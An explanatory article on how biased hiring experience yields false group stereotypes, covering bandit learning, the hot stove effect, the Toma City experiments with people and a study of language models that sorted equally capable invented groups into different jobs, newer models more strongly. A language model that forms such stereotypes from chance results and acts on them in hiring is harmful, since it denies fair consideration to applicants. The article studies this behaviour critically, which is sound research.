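# What language models conclude about group performance from biased hiring experience, and how such beliefs become self-fulfilling

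## How a decision-maker that sees only the people it hires can stay wrong

Employers learn how well people do a job largely by hiring them, and they rarely find out how the applicants they turned away would have done. Economists and psychologists have studied how this affects an employer's opinion of whole groups of workers, such as an ethnic group or the graduates of one university. The same question now applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because companies have begun using AI to help choose staff. About 90% of companies use AI somewhere in hiring, according to the trade news site Tech Brew. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports that the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use appeared only recently.

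Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave language models a hiring game set in an imaginary town. The models filled jobs one at a time with members of four invented groups and saw how each person they hired performed. In one version, the groups differed in how well they did each job, and afterwards the models were asked which group was best at a given job. They chose the right group 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

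The groups exist only in the game, so the models had no stereotypes about them to repeat. A model could therefore pass every test for familiar prejudices and still, after a few dozen hires, form a false opinion about who is good at what, which would then guide its next hires. Much of the explanation predates language models, and it doesn't require ill will or a bad memory.

### What the manager never sees

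Under selective feedback, a decision-maker learns the outcome only for the option it chose. Suppose a manager fills a vacancy from four applicants, one from each of four groups. The manager later learns whether the person hired did well, but learns nothing about the other three. After forty such vacancies, the manager has forty results and 120 missing outcomes, which are concentrated in the groups the manager thought less of along the way.

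Computer scientists study this situation as a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown chances of paying out, pulls one lever per round, and sees only what that machine pays. The player tries to collect as much as possible over all the rounds. Each pull can be used to learn about a machine (exploration) or to return to the one that has paid best so far (exploitation). Exploring an unfamiliar machine means giving up a pull on one that seems to work. In hiring, the groups are the machines and a good hire is the payout.

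Real hiring is a little more complicated because jobs differ. In a *contextual* bandit task, the chance of a payout depends on both the option and features of the situation, and the player can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, describe jobs by how much warmth (or trustworthiness) and how much competence they seem to require, two features psychologists often use to map stereotypes. Rating each feature as high or low gives four job categories. Doctors are high on both, garbage collectors are low on both, lawyers are high only on competence, and childcare aides are high only on warmth.

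The paper's example shows how one failure can affect hiring for a different job. Every group is equally good at every job, but the manager doesn't know this. The manager hires someone from the blue group as a garbage collector, and it goes well. The manager then hires another blue applicant as a doctor, who happens to be one of the few people who fail. Next, a veterinarian's post opens. The manager has never hired a veterinarian, but the job resembles a doctor's, so the manager picks someone from the yellow group, who does well. After these three hires, the manager has some reason to keep hiring blues for garbage collection and yellows for medicine, without ever having tried a blue veterinarian.

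### Thompson sampling, step by step

To see whether a more careful manager would do better, researchers compare people and models with a good method for bandit tasks. A standard one is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and has mathematical guarantees about its long-run performance. It chooses each option with a probability equal to the current probability that the option is the best one. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) applied it to choices among social groups.

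The method represents an uncertain opinion about a success rate as a beta distribution, a curve over all rates from 0 to 1 that is higher where a rate is more plausible. Two numbers determine the curve's shape. Here they are the count of successes plus one and the count of failures plus one. The expected success rate is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

A manager who follows Thompson sampling starts with a beta(1,1) curve for each of the four groups. The curve is flat, so every success rate is equally plausible, and the expected rate is 0.50. For each vacancy, the manager draws one random value from each group's curve and hires from the group with the highest draw. Suppose the red group wins the first draw and the hire succeeds. Red moves to beta(2,1), with an expected success rate of 0.67. The other three groups stay at 0.50 because the manager hired no one from them. Red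 is now more likely to win the next draw, and if it wins and the hire succeeds again, it moves to beta(3,1), with an expected rate of 0.75. If the second hire fails instead, red moves to beta(2,2), and its expected rate returns to 0.50.

It is easy to work out how much each result changes red's prospects. A draw from a flat curve falls below some value $x$ with probability $x$, so all three untried groups fall below it with probability $x^3$. After one success red's curve has the height $2x$, and its chance of winning the next draw is

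$$\int_0^1 2x \cdot x^3\,dx = \frac{2}{5}.$$

The same calculation gives the other rows below, with the three other groups untried throughout.

| Red's record so far | Belief about red | Expected success | Chance that red gets the next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hires | beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 25% |
| One success | beta(2,1) | 0.67 | 40% |
| Two successes | beta(3,1) | 0.75 | 50% |
| One success, one failure | beta(2,2) | 0.50 | 20% |
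| One failure | beta(1,2) | 0.33 | 10% |

(The fourth row may look odd, since red has the same expected rate as the untried groups and still gets fewer than a quarter of the jobs. The reason is that the manager now knows something about red, so very high draws have become less likely. Thompson sampling does give the unknown some credit.)

Now suppose every group has a true success rate of 0.90. Whichever group gets the first job will probably succeed, so it will probably get more jobs and succeed at those too. The manager's estimate for that group rises towards the correct 0.90, while the estimates for the neglected groups stay near 0.50, which is far too low, and the manager has less and less reason to check them. Bai found this pattern in fifty simulated games of forty rounds each. The simulated agents dealt mostly with one group and rated it above the others, while agents that chose at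 random spread their choices evenly and ended with more accurate estimates.

The simulated manager loses nothing by this mistake, because when all groups succeed at a rate of 0.90, hiring only reds works as well as any other choice. The harm falls on the people who never get hired. The same procedure can find real differences when they are large. When Bai gave the four groups success rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, it settled on the best group and estimated most of the groups accurately. Gaps of that size become visible within a few hires, because most groups keep failing and the manager tries others. When groups nearly always succeed and differ by only a few percentage points, the manager has no such reason to switch.

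### Why an early failure does more harm than an early success

A group that the manager tries once, with a bad result, is worse off than a group it never tries. Suppose the first blue hire fails and the next nine hires, all yellow, succeed, while red and green remain untried. Under Thompson sampling, yellow then has an 82% chance of getting the next job, red and green have 8% each, and blue has 1%. Blue's true success rate may be 0.90, like every other group's, but the manager is unlikely to hire from blue again soon, so it will be slow to learn this.

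A decision-maker corrects an undeserved good impression much sooner, because it leads to more hires from the group, and those hires show how well the group really performs. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The name comes from a story, retold in Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, about a cat that jumped on a hot stove once and would never jump on a stove again, even a cold one.

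The effect can arise even when a decision-maker only partly avoids a group. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a firm that prefers graduates of university A but takes some from university B when too few from A accept its offers. The firm still learns about B, but more slowly, and this is enough to produce a bias. In Denrell's numerical example, an option has a true average payoff of zero, and a learner starts with two observations. If their average is above zero, the learner takes ten more. Otherwise, it takes just one more.

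- With a lucky start, an average of +1, the first two observations sum to 2. The ten later ones add nothing on average, and the learner ends at 2/12, or 1/6.
- With an unlucky start, an average of −1, the learner divides a sum of −2 by only three observations and ends at −2/3.

Good and bad starts are equally likely, but a bad start leaves an error four times as large. If individual payoffs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the final estimate averages −0.141 and is below the true value in 58.7% of cases. More variable payoffs make the bias larger.

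Denrell studies Bayesian learners, who weigh evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes and so trust three observations less than twelve. Averaged over all such learners, the bias disappears. But under his assumptions (bell-shaped distributions, and more sampling after a better start), more than half of them still end up below the average they started from. Pessimists collect little evidence, so most of them stay slightly pessimistic. Optimists collect a lot, and many of them lower their estimates. The remaining optimists are far enough above the middle to balance the average, but there are fewer of them. So most managers in a firm can hold too low an opinion of some group even if none of them reasoned badly.

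More observations gradually remove the bias, provided the learner keeps collecting them. Denrell and March also found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, because a learner who reacts weakly to early results gives up on fewer good options. However, such a learner also tends to stay longer with poor options.

Something similar seems to happen in real firms. *Learning to Discriminate on the Job* (Benson and Lepage, 2025) used a large American retail chain's administrative records to follow managers as they hired workers of different races. Managers who happened to have bad early experiences with Black hires later hired markedly fewer Black workers, and the drop lasted. The records don't show what the managers believed, so the hot stove effect is an interpretation of this result, though a natural one.

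### Beliefs that escape testing and beliefs that come true

An employer practices what economists call statistical discrimination when it judges individuals by what it believes about the average of their group. The belief may be true or false, and the employer need not dislike the group.

Under selective feedback, an employer may be willing to learn but never receive the information that would correct its false beliefs about a group. This casts doubt on the usual assumption in economics, as described in *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022), that such beliefs will not last because employers who hold them lose money and so have every reason to learn better. The paper's own experiment gives another reason for doubt. Employers received information about the productivity of Black and White workers, and how they responded depended on their implicit biases.

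*Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) turns this second possibility into an economic model. Employers are unsure how productive one of two groups is and can find out only by hiring from it. Those with good early experiences hire more from the group, which corrects any excess optimism. Those with bad early experiences hire less from it, so they learn less and can go on discriminating indefinitely. Their pessimism doesn't change how productive the workers are. It is a self-confirming belief, meaning a false belief that lasts because the decisions it guides never produce the evidence against it. An experimental labor market supported the model's main predictions.

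The sociologist Robert Merton meant something different when he coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy." *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) defines it as a false belief that leads to behavior that makes it come true. One example is American trade unions after the First World War. White unionists believed that Black workers were strikebreakers by nature and kept them out of the unions. Thousands of Black workers, jobless and barred from union jobs, then took work from employers whose regular staff were on strike. The unionists could then cite this strikebreaking as evidence for their belief. Merton's evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking is that Black strikebreakers almost disappeared from industries whose unions later admitted Black members.

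Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks the process into steps. Someone believes that a person or group has a certain quality and acts on that belief, and the action causes the person or group to acquire the quality. The last step distinguishes Merton's unionists from Lepage's employers, because it requires the action to change the person or group, not just to make the belief look right to the believer. Biggs adds that the people involved must misunderstand this sequence and think the belief merely reflected the facts. He also asks whether a change of belief alone would have changed the behavior. He discusses another of Merton's cases, the poor schooling that white Americans gave Black children, and suspects that the belief in Black inferiority was more an excuse for hatred and fear than a cause of the behavior. The same could be true of the unions.

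We can tell a self-confirming belief from a self-fulfilling one by having somebody who doesn't hold it hire from the rejected group. The newcomer finds good workers straight away if the belief was only self-confirming. If it was self-fulfilling, the difference between the groups is real, and the newcomer has to undo its causes before it goes away. In the game that Wu and colleagues gave to language models, the experimenters set each group's chance of success in advance, and hiring doesn't change it. A model can therefore finish the game with a false belief that its own choices kept it from testing, but it can't make that belief true.

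## People in the Toma City hiring game

Wu and colleagues adapted their hiring game for language models from experiments on people. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022), online players ran a small business with local help in an imaginary place called Toma City. Its residents belonged to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the player saw one new person from each group and picked one as a helper. A good helper earned the player a point, worth one cent, and a bad one earned nothing. Players saw results only for the helpers they picked. At the end, they estimated how many times out of 100 a helper from each group would earn them a point.

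In the main test, all four groups had a success rate of 0.9, so the right answer for each was 90. Experiment 1 had 399 players in eight conditions. In one of the two most important conditions, 55 people chose their own helpers. In the other, the computer chose for 45 people and gave them ten helpers from each group in random order.

The choosers met their favourite group 22 times on average, the next two groups 10 and 7 times, and their least favourite group 5 times. (These averages add up to 44 in a game of 40 rounds, perhaps because they leave out players who never met a given group.) The choosers' estimates for the four groups averaged 86, 67, 57 and 42, from highest to lowest. For people with random meetings, the averages were 93, 88, 83 and 76.

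The drop from 93 to 76 after random meetings comes largely from the way the researchers averaged, so it isn't good evidence that those meetings left people with a bias. Different players had different favourites, so the researchers ranked each player's groups before averaging across players. Numbers ranked from highest to lowest slope downwards unless they are all equal. In the supplement to their paper's accepted manuscript, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) point out the same artifact in simulated players who choose at random, and therefore advise comparing one condition with another.

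Suppose someone meets ten people from each of four groups, each person with a 90% chance of success, and reports exactly the share of successes they saw. Luck will make some groups look better than others, and after ranking, the four averages come out at 98, 94, 88 and 80. The artifact alone therefore produces a gap of 18 points, which is close to the 17-point gap among people with random meetings but well below the choosers' gap of 44.

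The choosers rated their favourite group at 86, which was close to the truth, but they underrated the groups they had mostly stopped meeting. Sticking mostly with one group was still a sensible way to play. When the number of rounds is fixed, one can compute the best possible strategy by working backwards from the last round, and Bai and colleagues found that this strategy explores even less than Thompson sampling.

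Players who heard before the game that the Rekus were wealthy and generous saw even larger differences between the four equal groups than players who had heard nothing. *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning* describes a similar result from a sharing game, in which people who had learned a stereotype beforehand reported a difference in sharing that didn't exist.

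In other conditions the groups really differed, with success rates of 0.1 for the Weki, 0.3 for the Aima, 0.5 for the Tufa and 0.9 for the Reku. Players who chose for themselves mostly found the Reku and stayed with them. Their estimates of the groups' success rates were about as far apart as those of players who met the groups at random, and in these conditions the estimates should have been far apart. Bai and colleagues note that impressions of the groups that players met least were still inaccurate.

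Even so, people can learn real differences between groups from their own choices, at least when the game has only one task and the best group succeeds at it almost twice as often as the next best.

### Watching someone else's choices

Unlike the other players, the choosers in Experiment 1 had an uneven sample of the residents and had picked it themselves. Perhaps people think better of a group because they chose it. Experiment 2 separated the effect of choosing from the effect of uneven sampling, using 2,005 new players and four equally good groups.

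It used a yoked design, which pairs each new participant with an earlier one. Some players made no choices and watched the same sequence of helpers and results that an earlier chooser had seen. Others watched a chooser's sequence of helpers but saw different results. The last column below gives the standard deviation of each player's four estimates, averaged over players.

| What the player did | Average estimates, best to worst | Spread |
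|---|---|---|
| Had random meetings | 90, 84, 77, 68 | 8.8 |
| Chose helpers | 84, 72, 62, 52 | 12.9 |
| Watched a chooser's helpers and results | 89, 75, 65, 54 | 14.3 |
| Watched a chooser's helpers with other results | 91, 79, 70, 59 | 12.8 |

People who only watched a biased hiring sequence formed slightly more unequal beliefs than the people who had produced it, which Bai and colleagues hadn't predicted. The uneven sample is therefore enough to distort beliefs, and making the choices adds no visible distortion. It seems likely that a manager who takes over a colleague's hiring record could also adopt the colleague's mistaken opinions.

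Compared with random meetings, the spread was 5.5 points larger when people watched a chooser's helpers and results, and 3.9 points larger when they watched the same helpers with different results. Most of the distortion therefore seems to come from meeting some groups often and others rarely. The order in which good and bad results arrive has a smaller effect.

Assignment to conditions wasn't fully random. Each watcher was yoked to an earlier player, so the watchers joined about eight hours after everyone else. They were also somewhat younger, with more than 80% between 20 and 40, compared with just over 70% of the others. It is hard to see how these differences would produce the result, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences between the last three rows.

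A more serious doubt is how long such beliefs last. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents. The computer first showed 12 draws from one bag and 4 from the other, which led people to think the bags differed. They then made 84 draws of their own. When the more common ball won them points and the rare one did nothing, the early preference faded after about a third of the draws, and their final estimates for the two bags no longer differed reliably. When the common ball did nothing and the rare one lost them points, they still believed at the end that the bags differed.

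Each hire in Toma City earned a point or nothing, so on this evidence its players might have corrected themselves in a longer game. The comparison is loose, because the bag task had two options instead of four, a success rate of 75% instead of 90%, and a bias the experimenters had planted at the start. Simulated players using Thompson sampling were still underrating the neglected groups after 100 rounds. Employers may also see a bad hire as a loss, and the bias in the bag task lasted longer when people were trying to avoid losses.

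### Twenty real jobs

In the business game, a group could only seem better or worse than another, but real stereotypes are often more mixed. Bai and colleagues' paper *Costly Exploration* cites research showing that people in the United States tend to see Russians as competent but untrustworthy and Canadians as capable and friendly. To explain such mixtures, Bai and colleagues turned the Toma City game into a hiring game. Of the 1,310 participants in the paper's experiments, 100 rated jobs, 403 took part in the main hiring experiment, and 807 took part in a later test of remedies.

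The raters judged how American society views 24 jobs, scoring each for competence, warmth, social status and how much its members compete with others for resources. A clustering algorithm then grouped jobs with similar ratings into four categories. The researchers dropped four jobs that could have gone into more than one category, such as truck driver and nursing assistant, and kept 20. The table gives examples of what they expected to find in each category.

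| | High warmth | Low warmth |
|---|---|---|
| **High competence** | Doctors, veterinarians, teachers | Lawyers, bankers, politicians |
| **Low competence** | Childcare aides, receptionists, waiters | Janitors, dishwashers, cashiers |

In the main experiment, jobs in Toma City opened one at a time, in random order, for 40 rounds. Half of the players advised the mayor on which group to hire from for each job and learned whether the person hired did well. The other half watched the mayor choose at random. Members of every group had a 90% chance of success at every job.

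Four groups and twenty jobs make 80 possible pairings, so a player could try at most half of them in 40 rounds. Players had to apply what they learned about one job to similar ones. For example, players who found that Rekus made good custodians later recommended them as cashiers and dishwashers, without having seen a Reku do either job.

To show how this can produce stereotypes with two dimensions, Bai and colleagues simulated players who keep two weights for each group, one for competence ($w_c$) and one for warmth ($w_t$). A job has $c=1$ if it calls for high competence and $c=-1$ if it doesn't, and $t$ does the same for warmth. The simulated player predicts a group's chance of success as

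$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c c+w_t t)}}.$$

With both weights at zero, the prediction is 50% for every job. Suppose a Reku then does well as a janitor, a job with $c=t=-1$. This lowers both of the Rekus' weights, say to −0.5. The formula now gives Rekus a 73% chance of success as dishwashers, 50% as lawyers or childcare aides, and 27% as doctors. No Reku has worked as a doctor yet. The prediction is low only because a doctor's job is the opposite of a janitor's on both features.

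The simulated player next looks for a doctor in another group, and if that person succeeds, it starts to rate that group as warm and competent. After 40 rounds, each group tends to have its own kind of job and a matching reputation. The formula makes this easier than it should be, because it has no weight for a group being good at everything. People can think of a group that way, so we can't tell from the simulation alone whether they would behave like this.

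The human players sorted the groups into job categories. Bai and colleagues measured how evenly hires spread over the 16 combinations of group and job category, using entropy, a standard measure of disorder. Entropy would be 2.77 if hires were spread evenly, and 1.39 if each group held all the jobs in one category and the categories came up equally often. Players who made their own decisions averaged 2.17. The mayor's random choices averaged 2.65, slightly below the maximum because 40 random hires never spread out perfectly.

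The players also divided up 100 imaginary new applicants from each group. Those who had made their own decisions did this about as unevenly as before, at 2.17, while those who had watched the mayor averaged 2.61. This is the fairer comparison because both sets of players were making decisions.

The effect on beliefs was weaker. Players rated each group's warmth and competence from 1 to 5. The distance between the four groups on these two scales averaged 1.86 for players who had chosen and 1.53 for those who had watched, a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with about 1.3 standard deviations for the imaginary applicants. Ratings of status and cooperation differed more clearly, but in general people distinguished between the groups much more in how they treated them than in how they described them.

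Neither average alone can show that the stereotypes had two dimensions. Entropy would also fall to about 1.39 if a player hired Tufas for everything. The ratings would also lie far apart if a player thought Tufas good in every way and Wekis bad in every way. The clearest evidence comes from individual players. One gave Aimas most of the jobs like doctor, Tufas the jobs like lawyer, Wekis the jobs like childcare aide, and Rekus the jobs like janitor. That player then rated Aimas warm and competent, Tufas competent but cold, Wekis warm but incompetent, and Rekus neither warm nor competent. The researchers stress that players varied a lot and that many had weaker patterns.

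No human player hired for these twenty jobs in a city where the groups really differed, but Bai and colleagues simulated such cities. When the right group for a job category succeeded 90% of the time and the others 10%, the simulated players picked the right group at least 93% of the time. When the rates were 90% and 80%, they again settled almost entirely on one group for each category, but in the paper's example, that group had the highest success rate in only one of the four categories. So when the differences between groups are small, a player can hire as if they were large and still match most of the jobs to the wrong groups.

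### How this differs from other explanations of stereotypes

Psychologists have usually attributed stereotypes to flaws in the people who hold them, flaws in the samples those people see, or real differences between groups. Bai and colleagues designed Toma City to exclude these causes as far as possible.

Many theories start from people's motives to favour their own group or justify its place above others. The players belonged to none of the four groups and earned money only by choosing well. Wanting to earn money differs from wanting to be accurate, and Bai and colleagues use this difference to distinguish their account from confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Players could leave a group untested simply because hiring from another group was already earning them money.

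Limited attention and memory are harder to rule out. A well-known theory holds that people notice rare events more, so bad behavior by members of a small group, which is doubly rare, is especially memorable. The researchers kept the game short and simple, but players still had to keep track of 40 results. Players whose meetings were random had just as many to remember and came much closer to the truth, so memory limits alone can't explain why the choosers did worse.

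The theory about rare events also requires one group to be smaller than another, but Toma City's groups were equally large, and each had enough members to fill every job. Players made some groups rare in their own experience by not choosing them. The main experiments had no real differences between groups, since the researchers had set every success rate to 90%.

These results show that exploration can produce stereotypes on its own, but not how much of any real stereotype comes from it. Bai and colleagues present their account as an addition to older ones, and expect people who are already prejudiced or distracted to form even less accurate impressions.

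The researchers' larger claim is that other theories don't explain why stereotypes have more than one dimension. This has some merit, because a theory about favouring one's own group mainly predicts that outsiders will seem worse. But the researchers picked jobs that vary in warmth and competence, so they built those two dimensions into the game. They say they would expect stereotypes to be simply good or bad if jobs differed only in how good they were. The experiment explains how people can come to associate a group with the traits of the jobs it gets, but not why they see jobs in terms of warmth and competence.

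Bai and colleagues also warn against applying the results directly to real workplaces. Their players were American online workers who were paid a cent a point to make decisions about imaginary people, and the researchers want the test repeated with managers, university administrators and immigration officers. Another limit is that each player's stereotypes depended on early luck. Two players could finish the game with opposite opinions of the Tufa, whereas people in a real society largely share their stereotypes. Something else, such as people passing their opinions on to one another, would have to make those opinions more alike.

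## Language models in the same game when all groups are equally good

Wu and colleagues replaced the human players with language models and left the game almost unchanged, with the same town, twenty jobs and forty rounds. Every applicant again had a 90% chance of doing well at any job, so a model that sorted the groups into different jobs was reacting to luck or to something it had learned in training.

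The game runs as one long conversation. The opening message tells the model that it is a hiring consultant to the mayor, that the residents come from four ancestral villages, and that each good hire earns a bonus point. It also mentions that jobs may require different kinds of skills and lists the twenty jobs on four lines, one for each job category. In each round, the model receives one message with the job opening and, after it chooses, another with the result. All earlier messages stay in the conversation, so its full record is available at every choice, while the human players had to rely on memory.

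The models either gave only an answer (direct prompting) or wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of model and prompt and shuffled the jobs each time. They used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, including older and smaller ones. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 played under only one prompt because they are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to.

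The Chinese commentator 快刀青衣 (2026), in *AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见* ("The most hidden bias in AI hiring"), retells the paper's illustration of how a game can begin. The model hires an Aima as a teacher, and the hire fails by chance. It then infers that Aimas may be better suited to manual work and hires one as a garbage collector, which succeeds, also by chance. After that, the model treats this guess as established and picks a Reku when a doctor's post opens.

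### Measuring how far the groups are sorted

Bai's entropy measure also fell when one group got every job, a weakness that Wu and colleagues try to avoid by looking at each group separately. Their Stratification Index (SI) starts from the shares $p_1,\dots,p_4$ of a group's hires that fall in the four job categories. The group contributes

$$2-H,\qquad H=-\sum_{j=1}^{4}p_j\log_2 p_j .$$

$H$ is the entropy, in bits, of the group's jobs. When the hires are spread evenly, $H$ is 2 and the group contributes 0. When they all fall in one category, $H$ is 0 and the group contributes 2. The index is the average of these contributions over the four groups and then over all games.

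Suppose 70% of the Tufas' hires are in jobs like janitor and 10% are in each of the other three categories. The entropy is $0.7\times0.515+3\times0.1\times3.322=1.36$ bits, so the Tufas contribute about $2-1.36=0.64$. When the four categories come up equally often, the index is the amount of information that a worker's group gives about their job category. It ranges from 0, when knowing the group doesn't help predict the category, to 2, when the group determines the category.

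Even a manager who picks groups at random scores above zero, because each group gets only about ten hires, which rarely spread evenly. Chance adds about $3/(2n\ln 2)$ bits by a standard approximation when each group has $n$ hires, which is 0.22 bits for ten hires. Wu and colleagues measured 0.25.

The index can be high even when groups don't each have their own kind of job, because a group with a single hire has all its hires in one category and so contributes the full 2 bits. If a model hired 37 Tufas for all sorts of jobs and one person from each other group, a plain average over groups would be about 1.5. In an appendix, the researchers weight groups by their number of hires, which would mostly remove this problem, but the definition itself reads as a plain average. They also chart how groups and job categories line up for each model, and report that newer models come closer to one group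 per category. This supports interpreting the high scores as a sign that groups are sorted into different kinds of job.

A second measure scores how different two groups' mixes of jobs are, from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no overlap. This matters because two groups could both be tightly concentrated in the same job category.

### Models sort more than people do

The table gives the main results. Its last column converts each score to a simple case where every group has the same share of its hires in one category and the rest spread evenly over the other three.

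| Who chose | Stratification Index | Share in one category that gives this score |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, chain-of-thought | 0.89 | 78% |
| Leading models, mean | 1.39 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

The leading model of every family sorted the groups more than people did, though for Alibaba's Qwen the difference could be chance. The leading models also gave the groups more different job mixes. The difference between groups was 0.69 on average for these models, compared with 0.56 for people and 0.29 for random assignment.

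Because random hiring scores 0.25 bits, comparing how far each score is above that level is more informative than comparing the raw scores. The models' score of 1.39 is 1.14 bits above chance and people's score of 0.84 is 0.59 above, so the models' sorting is nearly twice as strong. News reports often put the gap at 65%, which comes from dividing 1.39 by 0.84.

These figures come from a January 2026 version of the paper. The team presented a revised version in July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and the abstract in ICML's *Oral 3C LLM Social Impact & Interpretability* draws the same conclusions. In August, 快刀青衣 still gave the same headline figures, 1.39 for the models and 0.84 for people.

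### Did the models learn the pattern or bring it with them?

The invented names were meant to exclude familiar prejudices, but a name can still sound more like a doctor's than a janitor's, and a model may favor whichever group is listed first. Wu and colleagues checked for this by comparing the jobs the same group received across games. Their third measure, the Group Assignment Stochasticity Index (GASI), would be near 0 if a model gave the Tufas the same mix of jobs every time. The leading models averaged 0.52 and people averaged 0.47, so the Tufas might be doctors in one game and janitors in the next, as one would expect if early luck determined which group got which jobs.

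That is a fair description of most of the models, but probably not of the two that sorted the groups most. Imagine a model that confines each group to one category and deals out the categories afresh in every game. A group would land in a different category three times out of four, and GASI would be 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4 under direct prompting and o3 came close to confining each group to one category, yet they scored only 0.30 and 0.48. They seem to have returned to certain arrangements more often than luck would produce. (GASI also falls when groups are less tightly sorted, so people's 0.47 doesn't imply the same habit.)

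The researchers also ran games with a single vacancy, where a model has no results to learn from. They ran 20 of these games for each of the 20 jobs and calculated one index from the 400 choices. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Because all of them are below the random level of 0.25, the researchers treat them as evidence that the models started without any associations.

But 0.25 is the chance level for a game of forty hires. With 400 hires, or about a hundred per group, the approximation above puts it near 0.02. Under chain-of-thought prompting, the models scored slightly higher than that, at 0.03 to 0.08. Under direct prompting, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.04, but GPT-4o scored 0.10, Llama 4 Maverick 0.14, Qwen 0.19 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.23. Some of these models apparently had slight leanings from the start, unless the index rose because they picked certain groups very rarely. This check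 did not include o3 or DeepSeek-R1.

A further experiment suggests what a pattern brought from training looks like. Wu and colleagues replaced the villages with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and the jobs with ones that people associate with each group according to earlier research, such as surgeon, security guard, housekeeper and programmer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted heavily, with indices from 1.21 to 1.52. But their GASI was between 0.14 and 0.30, compared with 0.51 to 0.60 with invented groups. The models gave each racial group much the same jobs in every game, and the researchers conclude that existing stereotypes were mostly responsible.

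Claude Sonnet 4's 0.30 with invented groups is at the edge of that range. By the researchers' own standard, one of their most striking results may therefore be due in good part to the model's initial leanings. Even a slight leaning could be enough if it steers the first few hires and their likely success then reinforces it. Gemini's results are much clearer evidence of learning within the game, because it had almost no initial leanings and its arrangement differed each time.

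### Newer and larger models sort more

Within each model family, the newer and larger models sorted the groups more than the older and smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4's index under direct prompting was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model from the same company. Because those two models differ in both age and size, the Gemini and Llama comparisons separate the two factors better. The three Gemini models are successive versions of the same product, and the Llama 3.2 models are of one generation but range from 3 to 90 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

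Newer and larger models generally do better than older ones on BBQ, a benchmark that tests for familiar social biases one question at a time. A company that relied on such a benchmark could therefore switch to a model that looks less biased but sorts people more by group once it starts learning from its own hires.

*AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that better models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes. A weak model may choose more or less at random, whereas a strong one chooses a group again after it has done well in similar jobs. This fits the figure for Claude 3 Haiku, which must have been below about 0.22, or no higher than random hiring. A model that ignored results could score the same, so a low index in this game isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment.

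The July version also covers newer models. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest, and reports that more capable models still sorted more. But Yildirim names o3 as the most extreme of all the models tested. If both accounts are right, GPT-5.4 sorted the groups less than o3, an older model from the same company, so the trend has at least one exception.

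Newer models have since replaced all of these, and there seems to be no independent replication on the current generation. The closest study, *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025), simulated workplaces made up of several interacting language models. Stereotypes emerged from the interactions across different kinds of models, which suggests that biased training data isn't the whole explanation. This makes the general phenomenon more believable, but because the experiment was different, it can't confirm the scores in the hiring game or the trend across model generations.

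### What happens when the game changes

To find out why the models sort, Wu and colleagues varied the game in several ways. (They also tried asking for fairness, which helped some models, and paying a bonus for variety, which helped far more.)

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the index for most leading models, but the drop was often small enough that it could have been chance. Only Qwen's index fell to the human range. A model that explains its choice can still treat two lucky results as a pattern, as in the example of the Aima teacher.

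Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, so raising it should make the hires more varied. The researchers raised it to 1.5 under direct prompting and saw no clear change in Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen's index fell, but only to 0.91. Under chain-of-thought prompting at this temperature, the models were writing gibberish after seven to ten rounds. Temperature may have little effect because the models' choices are already nearly certain. If a model gives one group a 99% chance at a temperature of 1 and splits the rest evenly among the other three, the favored group still has a 94% chance at 1.5.

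When nine hires out of ten succeed, a model has little reason to try anyone new. The researchers repeated the game with a 10% success rate for everyone, leaving out the reasoning models because of their cost. The models spread their hires more widely than before, especially when they wrote out their reasoning, but only GPT-4o under direct prompting and Claude Sonnet 4 under chain-of-thought prompting scored below the level of random hiring. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 with written reasoning and 1.23 without it. A game like this produces only about four successes, so Llama's direct answers seem to repeat its own earlier choices more than they respond to good results.

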